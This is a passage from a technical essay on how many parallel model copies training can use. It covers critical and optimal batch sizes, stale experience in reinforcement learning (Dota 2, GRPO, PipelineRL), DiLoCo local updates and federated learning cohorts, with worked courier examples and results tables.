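$$B_{\text{best}}=0.667\times D^{0.566}$$

For 600 billion tokens, this is about 3.1 million tokens per step. With ten times the data, the best batch size grows 3.7-fold and the number of steps grows 2.7-fold, so training time still grows, though a little more slowly than under the fit from Zhang and colleagues. The loss is fairly flat around the best batch size, so any batch within a roughly fourfold range wastes at most about 5% of the computing.

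Other published rules that Schaipp lists have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69, so ten times the data could raise the best batch size by a factor of 2.4 to 4.9. Schaipp's formula also predicts the loss poorly for very small and very large amounts of data. Its fitted value of $L_0$ is about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly, and that can't be right. The formula reproduces the finding that model size hardly affects the critical batch size, but this is weak support because the formula assumes that the batch and step terms don't depend on model size.

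In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in runs with a constant learning rate. They trained models with 122 million to 1 billion weights at batch sizes from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Given the same amount of text, small batches were ahead at first, but their progress slowed and larger batches overtook them. They conclude that the critical batch size no longer applies to such runs. They replace it with a minimum batch size, below which a model never reaches a given loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches that loss with the least text. Both rise as the target loss falls.

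The courier firm example shows why training stalls with small batches. At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the variance of the firm's quote settles at about 5.3 with one delivery per step, and at about $5.3/B$ with $B$ deliveries. To get the average squared error below 1, the firm needs at least six deliveries per step.

The firm could also reach the same result with one delivery per step by lowering the learning rate. The original theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, so the crossing curves show only that the theory fails when the learning rate is fixed. Zhou and colleagues tested a single learning rate, which they list as a limitation. The result still matters in practice because, they report, several large AI developers hold the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. In such a run, adding copies to a collective that has too few saves both data and time until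 the batch reaches its best size.

### Changing the batch size during a run

A rising noise scale is one reason to grow the batch during training. Zhou and colleagues compared a fixed batch of 4 million tokens with one that rose from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million, at intervals of 125 billion tokens. The rising batch gave a lower loss and better scores on two tests of general knowledge. It took about 140,000 steps over 500 billion tokens, compared with 125,000 for the fixed batch, so it did not speed up training. The advantage nearly vanished when they reduced weight decay, the setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Raising the learning rate along with the batch, as Merrill and colleagues did, gave no further improvement.

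A different argument for varying the batch doesn't require the noise scale to change at all. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, suppose that a lab has already fixed its learning-rate schedule, the number of steps and the total amount of data, and has only to decide how to divide the data among the steps. In their analysis, the noise in step $t$ adds to the final loss in proportion to

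$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{B_t\,R_t}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step, $B_t$ is the batch size and $R_t$ is the sum of all the learning rates still to come. Noise from an early step does little harm because later steps have time to correct it. Minimizing the total gives a batch size proportional to $\eta_t/\sqrt{R_t}$.

The best batch-size schedule therefore depends on how the learning rate changes. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the best batch size is constant. If it stays constant for 90% of the steps and then falls linearly to zero, the batch should start at about half its average size and grow to 2.3 times the average. If it follows a cosine curve, which flattens out as it reaches zero, the batch should shrink towards the end.

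Li and colleagues tested the schedule on models with up to 7 billion weights and report that it improved computing efficiency by 6% to 15%. It also raised 15 of 16 benchmark scores, mostly by a little. Their derivation is exact only for bowl-shaped losses and plain gradient descent, but after the first phase of training, the formula predicted a language model's loss curves well. They also tested the common shortcut of raising the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate. With the same amount of text, this gave a higher loss every time, by 0.017 to 0.743. Adding more copies late in training is therefore not a substitute for lowering the learning rate.

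### Competing definitions of the limit

The table puts the definitions behind these numbers side by side.

| Definition | What stays fixed | Where the limit falls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical batch, original definition (McCandlish and colleagues) | Target loss | Steps and data are both twice their minimum | 5.7 million tokens, for 25 billion training tokens |
| Critical batch, 20% rule (Zhang and colleagues) | Target loss | 20% more steps than perfect scaling | 1.3 million tokens, for the same model and data |
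| Branched training (Merrill and colleagues) | 2 billion further tokens | Largest batch whose loss stays within 0.01 of smaller ones | 17 million tokens, after 500 billion training tokens |
| Best batch (Schaipp) | Total data | Lowest final loss | 0.5 million tokens, for 25 billion training tokens |
| Minimum batch (Zhou and colleagues) | Target loss and learning rate | Smallest batch that can reach the target | Rises as the target falls |

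The first, second and fourth rows describe similar amounts of training, yet the largest figure is 11 times the smallest. A company that pays for every token should stay near the best batch size, but one with spare copies and plenty of data can exceed it. Zhang and colleagues' fitted curve implies that, for the largest model they trained, raising the batch from 1.3 to 5.7 million tokens cuts the steps from about 21,000 to 7,800 but uses 63% more text.

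## Reinforcement learning, where each batch is fresh experience

In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This is the method in use that comes closest to the collective Hinton and Patel describe, because the copies produce the experience they learn from, whereas in pretraining they train only on text that people wrote.

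Experience of this kind goes out of date. A page of text is equally useful whichever weights read it, but an attempt at a task shows how one particular set of weights behaves, and every step changes the weights. Suppose the courier firm now has a model that picks the route for each delivery. The motorway takes 30 minutes and the back roads take 20. The model picks between them at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. A common rule for combining the copies' results is

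$$\bar{g}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(R_i-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the route copy $i$ took, $R_i$ is its score, $b$ is a baseline such as the average score, and $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability the model gives to that route. The last factor is the change in the weights that makes the route more likely. Moving the weights along $\bar{g}$ therefore makes routes more likely if they scored above the baseline and less likely if they scored below it.

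While the model picks the motorway on 80% of trips, the average trip takes 28 minutes. After some training it picks the motorway on only 20% of trips, and the average is 22 minutes. A batch of 100 trips from the old weights still contains 80 motorway trips, so it describes behaviour that the model no longer shows. The firm can correct for this by counting each trip in proportion to how much more often the new weights would choose that route. A motorway trip then counts 0.25 times (20% divided by 80%) and a back-road trip counts 4 times. This factor is the importance ratio, $\rho$. It makes the average correct, but 80% of the total now comes from just 20 trips, so the average is noisier. The effective sample size measures the loss:

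$$\frac{\left(\sum\rho_i\right)^2}{\sum\rho_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{325}\approx 31$$

The 100 old trips are worth about 31 fresh ones. Old experience loses more of its value the further the weights move, so a collective can't stockpile it to learn from later.

### Eight times the data per step in Dota 2

OpenAI's Dota 2 project provided an early test of how much fresh experience one update can use. Berner and colleagues compared a batch of about 123,000 time steps with one of 983,000. A time step is one decision by the agent, which acted on every fourth frame of the game. The team added machines to play games as well as to compute gradients, so the extra data in the larger batch came from new play. With eight times as much data per update, the agent needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach the same skill, so it used about 3.2 times as much experience.

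The skill level in that comparison was 175, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. These runs lasted about a week, so they cover only the early part of training. The speed-up was larger at higher skill levels, which fits the finding that the noise scale grows during training. Berner and colleagues estimated that their full run, which took two months with the larger batch, would have taken at least five months with the smaller one.

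On the trade-off curve, a 2.5-fold saving from an eightfold batch implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps. This is probably too low, because the curve assumes the best learning rate for each batch size and the team couldn't afford to retune it. The argument of Malladi and colleagues implies that, with Adam and an unchanged learning rate, an eightfold batch makes each step about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times as productive while noise dominates. The measured 2.5 is close to this ceiling, so the agent might have gained much more from the larger batch with a higher learning rate.

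### Stale games and reused games

A game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours on the training machines, which ran it at about half its normal speed. Early in the project, each copy played a whole game with the weights it had at the start before sending the recording for training. By then the weights had changed thousands of times, and Berner and colleagues found that the gradients from this old data were "often useless or destructive". Perfectly fresh data would have required pausing training until the games finished, which would have allowed one update every two hours.

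The team solved this by having copies send unfinished games. Each copy sent 256 time steps at a time, about 34 seconds of play, then fetched newer weights and continued the same game. A piece of a game has no winner to score it by, so the network also learned a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given position. An action's score came mostly from the rewards over the next few dozen time steps, and the value function estimated the rewards from the rest of the game, so cutting the recording at 256 time steps lost little.

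To measure how stale data affects learning, the researchers deliberately delayed the data by holding it in a queue. A delay of about eight versions of the weights slowed learning significantly. The system published a new version every 32 updates, so eight versions are about 256 updates, or a few minutes in a run that lasted months. The final system kept most data within one version of the current weights.

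The researchers also tested how often they could train on the same piece of play. Using it two or three times could halve the speed of learning. When they cut the number of machines playing games to an eighth, each piece of play went into about six updates on average, and the agent stalled at a rating below 75. A simple scripted player that beats beginners rates about 105. The best result came from using each piece of play about 0.57 times on average, so nearly half of it went unused. Cutting the number of machines also reduced the variety of games in progress, so reuse may not explain the whole effect. Still, the results suggest that adding copies works better than reusing each copy's experience more often.

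### When one copy and 256 copies learn equally well

Some of the damage from stale data comes from the learning algorithm. OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how fast the model's behaviour can change. Once an action's probability has moved more than about 20% from its value under a reference set of weights, PPO gives no further credit for moving it. The reference is normally the weights that collected the data.

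Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out that these old weights are used for both the importance ratio and the speed limit. The ratio is correct only if it uses the weights that collected the data, while the speed limit can use any recent weights. When the data are stale, using the collecting weights for both keeps the model close to weights it moved away from long ago, and using recent weights for both makes the ratios wrong and training very unstable. The researchers used the collecting weights for the ratio and recent weights for the limit, then delayed the data in 16 simple video games. Performance held up until the data were about eight rounds old, where a round is one cycle of collecting play and training on it. With their default settings, eight rounds is about 190 updates and over 500,000 time steps of play.

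The same change lets the algorithm work with very different numbers of copies. Hilton and colleagues call an algorithm batch-size invariant if adjusting its other settings can compensate for a change in batch size, so that the model learns the same amount from each piece of data. Google's researchers called this perfect scaling. Ordinary PPO lacks this property because fewer copies collect less play between updates to the reference, which affects how fast the model can change. Hilton and colleagues replaced the reference with a running average of recent weights that always covers the same amount of play, and they adjusted Adam's learning rate by the square-root rule.

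They then cut the number of copies from 256 to 64, 16, 4 and finally 1. The average normalized final score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest groups, or 0.019 with one outlying game excluded. So 256 copies learned about as much from each frame as one copy playing alone, with 1/256 as many updates. However, the test covers only small collectives, with at most about 8,000 time steps per update, and the researchers didn't look for the batch size at which invariance fails.

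### A 30-billion-weight language model

Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) looked for the critical batch size in language models in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that needs no value function. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the baseline for each attempt is the average score of its group. If two attempts out of eight are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, so the team discarded such groups and counted only the responses it kept.

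The model was a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It trained on 4,853 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each problem in a batch, and the team used each batch for one update. They scaled Adam's learning rate by the square-root rule. The target was a score of 77% on two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

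| Responses per update | Problems per update | Updates to target | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

From 1,024 to 8,192 responses, each doubling of the batch halved the number of updates and left the total amount of data unchanged. If each copy contributes one response per update, 8,192 copies would need an eighth as many updates as 1,024 copies. Doubling the batch again to 16,384 responses cut the number of updates by only a fifth, so the total amount of data rose 1.6-fold.

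The last doubling of the batch size halved the number of updates again without using more data, which is inconsistent with a smooth trade-off curve. This is probably because the measurements are coarse. The team checked the score only about every 40,000 responses, so a run could have reached the target well before the check that recorded it. The row for 2,048 responses instead understates the data needed, since the score there was 76.7%, just short of the target. The amounts of data used in the four rows from 1,024 to 8,192 responses could easily differ by a quarter or more without the table showing it.

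The smallest batch used the least data, and the two largest used 1.9 times as much. That is close to double, so by the original definition the critical batch size for this task is probably around 16,000 to 33,000 responses.

The gradient lengths give a similar figure. When a gradient is mostly noise, doubling the batch should shrink its length to about 71% of its previous value. The Tencent team found roughly this shrinkage up to 8,192 responses, but going from 16,384 to 32,768 shrank the length only to 82%. The formula for calculating the noise scale from two batch sizes then gives about 30,000 responses. With that noise scale, the length over the smaller batches should fall as the batch size to the power of −0.46, and the team measured −0.47. The estimate is rough because it uses typical lengths from a whole stretch of training, but the noise scale and the direct measurement agree much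 better here than they did in pretraining.

### What happens without a new learning rate

In one run, the Tencent team doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses without changing the learning rate. The model needed 100 updates to reach the target, compared with 120 with the original batch and 60 when the learning rate rose by the square-root rule. It used 1.67 times as much data as the run with the original batch and took 42% longer. A lab that ran only this test would conclude that the task can't use more than about 1,000 copies, when it can use at least eight times as many. OpenAI Five's batch test had the same weakness.

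The number of hours in the table fell much less than the number of updates because the team used the same machines throughout, and with the total data held constant, those machines had to generate the same number of responses whatever the batch size. The 29% time saving at 8,192 responses came from using the chips more fully. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one response as for many generated in parallel. A collective with eight times as many machines would save more time, but the experiment didn't include one.

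### How far the Tencent result carries

The study covers one laboratory's work on one narrow kind of task, and several details of the set-up could have led it to underestimate the limit. The largest batch drew on 4,096 different problems, 84% of the training set. Doubling the batch would mostly have added more attempts at the same problems, so a larger and more varied set of problems might have supported more copies.

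The team also changed only the learning rate, while the full rule from Malladi and colleagues also shortens the window over which Adam averages past gradients. With the usual settings, that window covers roughly the last ten updates, which is longer than the entire six-update run at the largest batch size. The researchers acknowledge that their restricted tuning could explain the loss of alignment. On the other hand, a long training run on new skills might behave differently, because this model could already follow instructions and solve many of the problems, and it reached the target in at most 200 updates.

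In a second set of experiments, the limit on batch size was lower. Li and colleagues at Tencent trained one of the company's own models with PPO on 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic, with one response to each problem. The model learned about equally well from the same amount of data with batches of 256 to 2,048 responses, but less well with batches of 4,096. The model, the problems and the algorithm all differed from the GRPO experiment, so the cause of the lower limit is unclear. One possible cause is the value function, here a second network trained alongside the first. Its gradients stayed noisy and hardly shrank as the batch grew, so it may have its own limit.

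### More attempts can find what fewer attempts miss

So far the benefit of a larger batch has been a more accurate average. Reinforcement learning offers another benefit, because a larger batch can contain a success that a smaller one would have missed. Suppose the model solves a certain problem once in 200 attempts. If it makes $N$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{N}$$

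If a model solves a problem in about 0.5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 8% with 16 attempts and 92% with 512. Without a success, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Averaging more failures doesn't help, but a single success gives the model an example of a solution.

Liu, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *BroRL* (2025) on a language model of 1.5 billion weights that had gone through 3,000 rounds of reinforcement learning and had stopped improving. One version continued with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per round. The other made 512 attempts at each of 128 problems per round and used a learning rate raised by the square-root rule.

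| Attempts per problem | Further rounds | Responses generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

With about the same number of responses, the version that made 512 attempts per problem took a fifth as many rounds and scored higher on all three tests. The gains are small. In a separate comparison with equal computing, it solved 0.33 percentage points more on a set of over 10,000 test problems. Larger groups of attempts were less likely to be all right or all wrong, so 62% of the responses were usable, compared with 41% for groups of 16. The machines also wrote responses about twice as fast, for the same reason as in the Tencent experiment.

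Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration. In their analysis of a single update, tokens the model has tried always shift probability towards correct answers, while tokens it hasn't tried can shift it either way. More attempts leave fewer likely tokens untried, which reduces the risk of a harmful shift.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more attempts per problem from the effect of a larger total batch, which also grew eightfold, from 8,192 usable responses per round to 65,536. Suppose every problem has a success rate of 1 in 200. Then 512 attempts produce about 2.6 successes on average, whether they all go to one problem or are spread over 32 problems with 16 attempts each. On this simple account, the number of successes depends on the total number of attempts, and concentrating them helps mainly when there are few problems to work on.

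The Tencent team compared groups of 8 and 16 responses per problem while holding the total number of responses fixed, and found nearly identical learning curves. That supports counting total responses, but the team had already removed every problem the model never solved, where extra attempts could matter most. Its groups were also far smaller than BroRL's 512. BroRL's results are consistent with a real exploration effect, but they come from one small model and only two group sizes. Some of the harder tests improved with neither method, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may have been too few there.

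A large collective can find rare solutions quickly. If a solution turns up on average once in 200,000 attempts, a collective that makes a million attempts with the same weights has a 99% chance of finding it in a single round. Measuring the noise scale can't reveal this benefit in advance, because a batch with no successes contains no information about the solution. The benefit also requires that the current weights succeed at least occasionally.

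### Training while the copies are still working

Responses from a language model vary widely in length, and a long one can take several minutes. If every copy has to finish before the next update, much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest ones are done. Asynchronous training avoids this because copies keep working while other machines update the weights. In OpenAI Five, a synchronous version with perfectly fresh data learned about as much per update as the asynchronous one, but the asynchronous version reached a rating of 150 nearly three times sooner.

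Overlapping generation with training makes the data stale, because some responses come from older weights. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes learning speed as the gain in reward per response multiplied by the number of responses per hour. Waiting for fresh data keeps the gain per response high, while overlapping the work raises the number of responses per hour. A common compromise is to generate enough responses for several updates and then make those updates in a row, so the last update uses data from weights that are several updates old.

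Piché and colleagues varied the number of updates per round for a model with 7 billion weights that learned mathematics from batches of 1,024 responses. With 8 or 16 updates per round, the model learned as much from each response as it did under PipelineRL. With 32, learning became slower and unstable later in training, and with 64 it broke down completely.

PipelineRL reduces staleness by giving copies new weights partway through a response, so the end of a long answer comes from newer weights than the beginning. On 128 GPUs, it reached the same reward about twice as fast as the conventional method with 32 updates per round. Some tokens were more than 50,000 responses, or about 50 updates, behind the trainer, but most were much fresher. The effective sample size therefore stayed about as high as in the conventional method with eight updates per round.

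A more recent controlled test found harm at shorter delays. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights at ByteDance and capped how many updates old the data could be. Larger caps slowed early learning, and a cap of eight updates slowed it most. After up to 300 updates, fully asynchronous training without any filter averaged 36.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for synchronous training. The gap was much wider for a model with 4 billion weights that could also run code during its reasoning, which scored 29.2% with asynchronous training and 45.1% with synchronous training. Asynchronous updates took about 26 seconds each and synchronous ones about 97, so asynchronous training could make nearly four times as many updates in the same time.

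The tolerable delay therefore ranges from under eight updates at ByteDance to about 190 in the video games. Counting updates is a poor measure of staleness because how much an update changes a model's behaviour varies widely with the learning rate, the algorithm and the stage of training. The effective sample size is a better guide because it measures how much the probabilities have changed.

Delays also vary within a single batch. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds a long tail of very old tokens.

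PPO's usual rule sets the same limit on policy change for every token, whatever its age. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that training becomes increasingly brittle under this rule as staleness grows. A limit tight enough to stop the oldest tokens from pushing the weights too far also holds back learning from the fresh tokens that make up most of the batch. The paper proposes adapting the limit to how stale the data are.

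GRPO adds its own delay because it can't train on a response until the whole group has finished. With eight responses to a problem, one that finishes early waits for the other seven while the weights keep changing. *Li²SAO* (2026) measured the share of tokens that came from weights more than one update old. Under GRPO, this was nearly all tokens throughout training, while the share fell markedly for a method that trains on single responses. Very large groups like BroRL's would presumably wait longer, since the slowest of 512 responses is usually slower than the slowest of eight.

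Li and colleagues at ByteDance divide the age of a response into the updates that pass while a copy writes it and the updates that pass while it waits for the trainer. If a copy starts a response with version 100 of the weights and finishes at version 103, and the trainer uses it at version 108, the first tokens are eight updates old, three from writing and five from waiting. The writing delay depends on the length of the response. The waiting delay grows when copies produce responses faster than the trainer can use them, and adding copies then only makes the queue longer and the data older.

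Their method, PACE, deletes finished responses whenever the queue exceeds a target size. Deleting the oldest first would tend to remove long answers to hard problems, so PACE also checks how much the model's probabilities have changed on the part already written, and is less likely to delete a response when they have changed little. Discarding some of the copies' responses improved learning, and asynchronous training reached 41.3% on the mathematics tests, matching the synchronous method with 47% less computing time. The smaller model, which could run code, reached 47.9% with the filter, compared with 45.1% for the synchronous method. The filter added only about two seconds to each update.

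## Using more copies than one batch can absorb

PACE deletes responses that the trainer can't use in time. A company with surplus copies can also let groups of them train separately and combine the results, save their experience for later training steps, run many training experiments at once, or assign copies different tasks to learn. Most of these options raise the number of useful copies by a modest factor. Assigning different tasks can raise it much further, but only if the tasks are separate.

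### Training apart, then averaging

Data parallelism averages gradients at every step. With local updates, each group of copies takes many steps on its own, and then the groups average their weights. Each separately trained version of the weights is called a replica.

The best-known version for language models comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for distributed low-communication training. Every replica starts a round from the same shared weights $\theta$ and takes $H$ steps on its own data, usually with AdamW. Replica $m$ ends up at $\theta_m$. The replicas then pool their total movements:

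$$\Delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta-\theta_m)$$

where $M$ is the number of replicas. A second, "outer" optimizer treats $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient and uses it, with momentum, to update the shared weights. Every replica loads the new weights and the next round begins.

Suppose 1,000 courier copies each keep a private quote, starting at 20 minutes, and update it after each of 30 deliveries with $\eta=0.1$. The final quotes average 29.6 minutes, but each typically differs from that by 2.3 minutes. Averaging all 1,000 reduces this noise to about 0.07 minutes. If the copies had pooled their gradients after every delivery, they would also have reached 29.6, but with 30 exchanges instead of one. So local updates reduce communication, which helps when the copies are in different data centres, but not the number of steps here, because each copy still makes 30 deliveries one after another.

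The two methods agree exactly in this example because the gradient changes in proportion to the quote. In a neural network, the gradient doesn't change proportionally, so replicas drift apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer replicas train alone, the less their average resembles the update that closely synchronized training would have made.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a language model with 150 million weights. They trained it for 24,000 ordinary steps, then for 64,000 more in which each replica processed about 0.5 million tokens per step and the replicas synchronized every 500 steps. The table compares ways of using eight times as much text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

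| Method | Text used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| One replica, batch eight times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas with DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

Eight replicas achieved 80% of the improvement that came from training for eight times as many steps, in an eighth of the time. The larger batch achieved 62%, but it may have been at a disadvantage because the team tuned the outer optimizer and left the ordinary training settings unchanged.

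Adding more replicas soon helped very little. Each replica trained for the same number of steps, so 64 replicas used 64 times as much text as one. Perplexity fell from 15.08 with eight replicas to 15.02 with 16 and 14.95 with 64. A single replica that took eight times as many steps did better than the 64 replicas together, using an eighth as much text. It made little difference whether each replica trained on a random share of the text or on passages with similar content, which is encouraging for copies that do different jobs.

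### How far DiLoCo moves the limit

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, with an exchange every 30 steps. For each model and number of replicas, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text.

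| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty for splitting the work shrank as models grew, and two replicas slightly beat data parallelism on the largest models. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches. For a model with 2.4 billion weights, the fitted formulas predict that the best batch size for eight replicas is about 3.5 times that for data parallelism, so training would take less than a third as many steps.

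Much of this gain comes from DiLoCo's outer optimizer rather than from having several replicas. By the same formulas, a single replica with the outer optimizer already has a best batch size about 1.7 times that of data parallelism. With one replica there is nothing to average, so the improvement must come from the outer optimizer's extra momentum.

In a formula fitted to all the replica counts together, the best total batch size is proportional to the number of replicas raised to the power of 0.34. Eight replicas can therefore use about twice the batch of one, which halves the number of steps. If the formula held for a million replicas, they could use about 110 times the batch of one. That figure is unreliable because the fit covers at most eight replicas, but it illustrates how slowly the best batch size grows.

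### Why quality falls with more replicas

Quality fell further in later experiments with more replicas. In *LACCO* (2026), which used a model with 134 million weights and a fixed total batch, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.941 with two replicas to 3.143 with 16. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 96 replicas on a model with 512 million weights. It fixed the total batch at about 2 million tokens, so every run took about 5,000 steps regardless of the number of replicas. The table gives the final loss for different optimizers inside the replicas. SPlus is a simplified relative of SOAP.

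| Optimizer | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | Change at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | +12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | +8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | +4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | +2% |

AdamW performs much worse with many replicas. With 96, its loss was higher than the 2.880 that a model with 178 million weights reached when trained with data parallelism on about a third as much text.

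Replicas do worse than data parallelism mainly because modern optimizers rescale each gradient, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from averaging first. Drift between replicas matters less. On the smaller model, 64 replicas using AdamW did 11% worse than data parallelism when they exchanged weights every 30 steps, and still did 10% worse when they exchanged weights after every step and had no time to drift.

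Suppose the courier's quote is 29 minutes and the optimizer moves it by a fixed amount in whichever direction the gradient points. The gradient from a single delivery points the right way 54% of the time. If 1,000 copies each move their quote after one delivery and then average the quotes, most of the moves cancel, and the average shifts in the right direction by about 8% of the fixed amount. If the copies average their gradients first, the direction is almost always right and the quote moves the full amount. A higher outer learning rate can lengthen the step, but the shortfall for each weight depends on how noisy its gradient is.

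Belilovsky and colleagues argue that SOAP and SPlus have a smaller penalty because they spread each replica's noise more evenly across directions, so no direction stays especially noisy after averaging. The penalty also shrank with model size. With 64 replicas, SPlus was 3% worse than data parallelism on the smaller model and about 1% worse on the larger one.

Pretraining loss may also miss some of the damage. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), an experiment with a chatbot-training pipeline, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on pretraining loss, but performance collapsed in the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Switching back to ordinary synchronized training for those stages didn't restore it. The paper's hypothesis is that the replicas' internal representations had drifted apart. This is a concern for collectives, whose copies would do most of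 their learning after pretraining.

### Thousands of devices with their own data

Federated learning is the closest measured example of many separate learners updating one model. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random group of phones or other devices, called a cohort. Each device trains on its own data and sends back only the change to its weights, so the data never leave the device. The server then averages these changes. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens as the cohort grows.

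They simulated the devices on four data sets: photographs, handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, lines from 715 speaking roles in Shakespeare, and posts by about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Each device held one person's data, except for the photographs, which they divided among 500 devices. Training lasted 1,500 rounds.

Going from one device per round to ten often sped up learning a lot. Beyond a threshold, typically between 10 and 50 devices, adding more made little or no difference. Fifty devices were 10% of the photograph devices but only about 0.015% of the Stack Overflow users, so a shortage of new people to learn from doesn't explain why the gains faded.

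The researchers traced much of the problem to the directions of the updates. After training on its own data, each device returned a change almost perpendicular to the other devices' changes, so averaging cancelled most of it. The average of $M$ perpendicular updates of equal length is only $1/\sqrt{M}$ times as long as one of them, so a cohort of 200 moved the weights about half as far per round as a cohort of 50. When each device sent a plain gradient instead of training locally, the average shrank only slightly as the cohort grew.

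The theory of the gradient noise scale implies that an average that keeps shrinking this way is still mostly noise, so larger cohorts should help if the server takes longer steps. The researchers had tuned the learning rates with 50 devices per round, which probably explains some of the flattening. But raising the server's learning rate with the square root of the cohort size improved accuracy on the photographs, while on Shakespeare it raised accuracy on the training data and lowered it on new data. Raising the rate in proportion to cohort size made training collapse with more than 100 devices. Dividing the average update by its length worked better, improving training accuracy for most tasks and cohort sizes.

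Large cohorts also caused sudden drops in accuracy. On the handwriting data, with learning rates chosen for 10 devices, some runs lost at least half their accuracy in a single round. This happened in 80% of the runs with 800 devices and none of those with 10. A larger cohort is more likely to include a device whose data the model handles so badly that the device sends back an enormous update. Capping the size of the updates stopped these drops.

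Large cohorts also needed many more examples to reach the same accuracy. With one optimizer, cohorts of 50 to 400 devices reached about the same training accuracy on the photographs, but the larger ones did worse on new images. Another approach was to start with 50 devices and double the cohort every 300 rounds, up to 800. This avoided much of the extra data use and came close to the accuracy of a large fixed cohort, but never beat a fixed cohort of 800.

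These results look much worse for parallel learning than DiLoCo's, probably because of how much data each learner sees. A DiLoCo replica processed hundreds of millions of tokens between exchanges, while a typical writer in the handwriting data had about 200 examples. An update from so few examples reflects the writer's quirks as much as anything the writers have in common. A copy that works one job for a day may be more like one of these devices than a DiLoCo replica. The networks were also small and the largest cohort had 1,024 devices, so the thresholds may not carry over to large language models.

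### Saving experience for later steps

A collective can also store the experience it gathers and train on it in smaller batches. In the earlier example, the task needs at least 1,000 steps and has a critical batch size of 10,000 attempts. Suppose a million copies each make one hour-long attempt per round, and each training step takes 10 seconds whatever its batch size. The company can use the million attempts in one step or divide them among several. The table applies the trade-off curve to these options, assuming that stored attempts are as useful as fresh ones.

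| Steps per round | Attempts per step | Rounds needed | Total steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 42 days |
| 10 | 100,000 | 110 | 1,100 | 4.7 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.1 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1.7 days |

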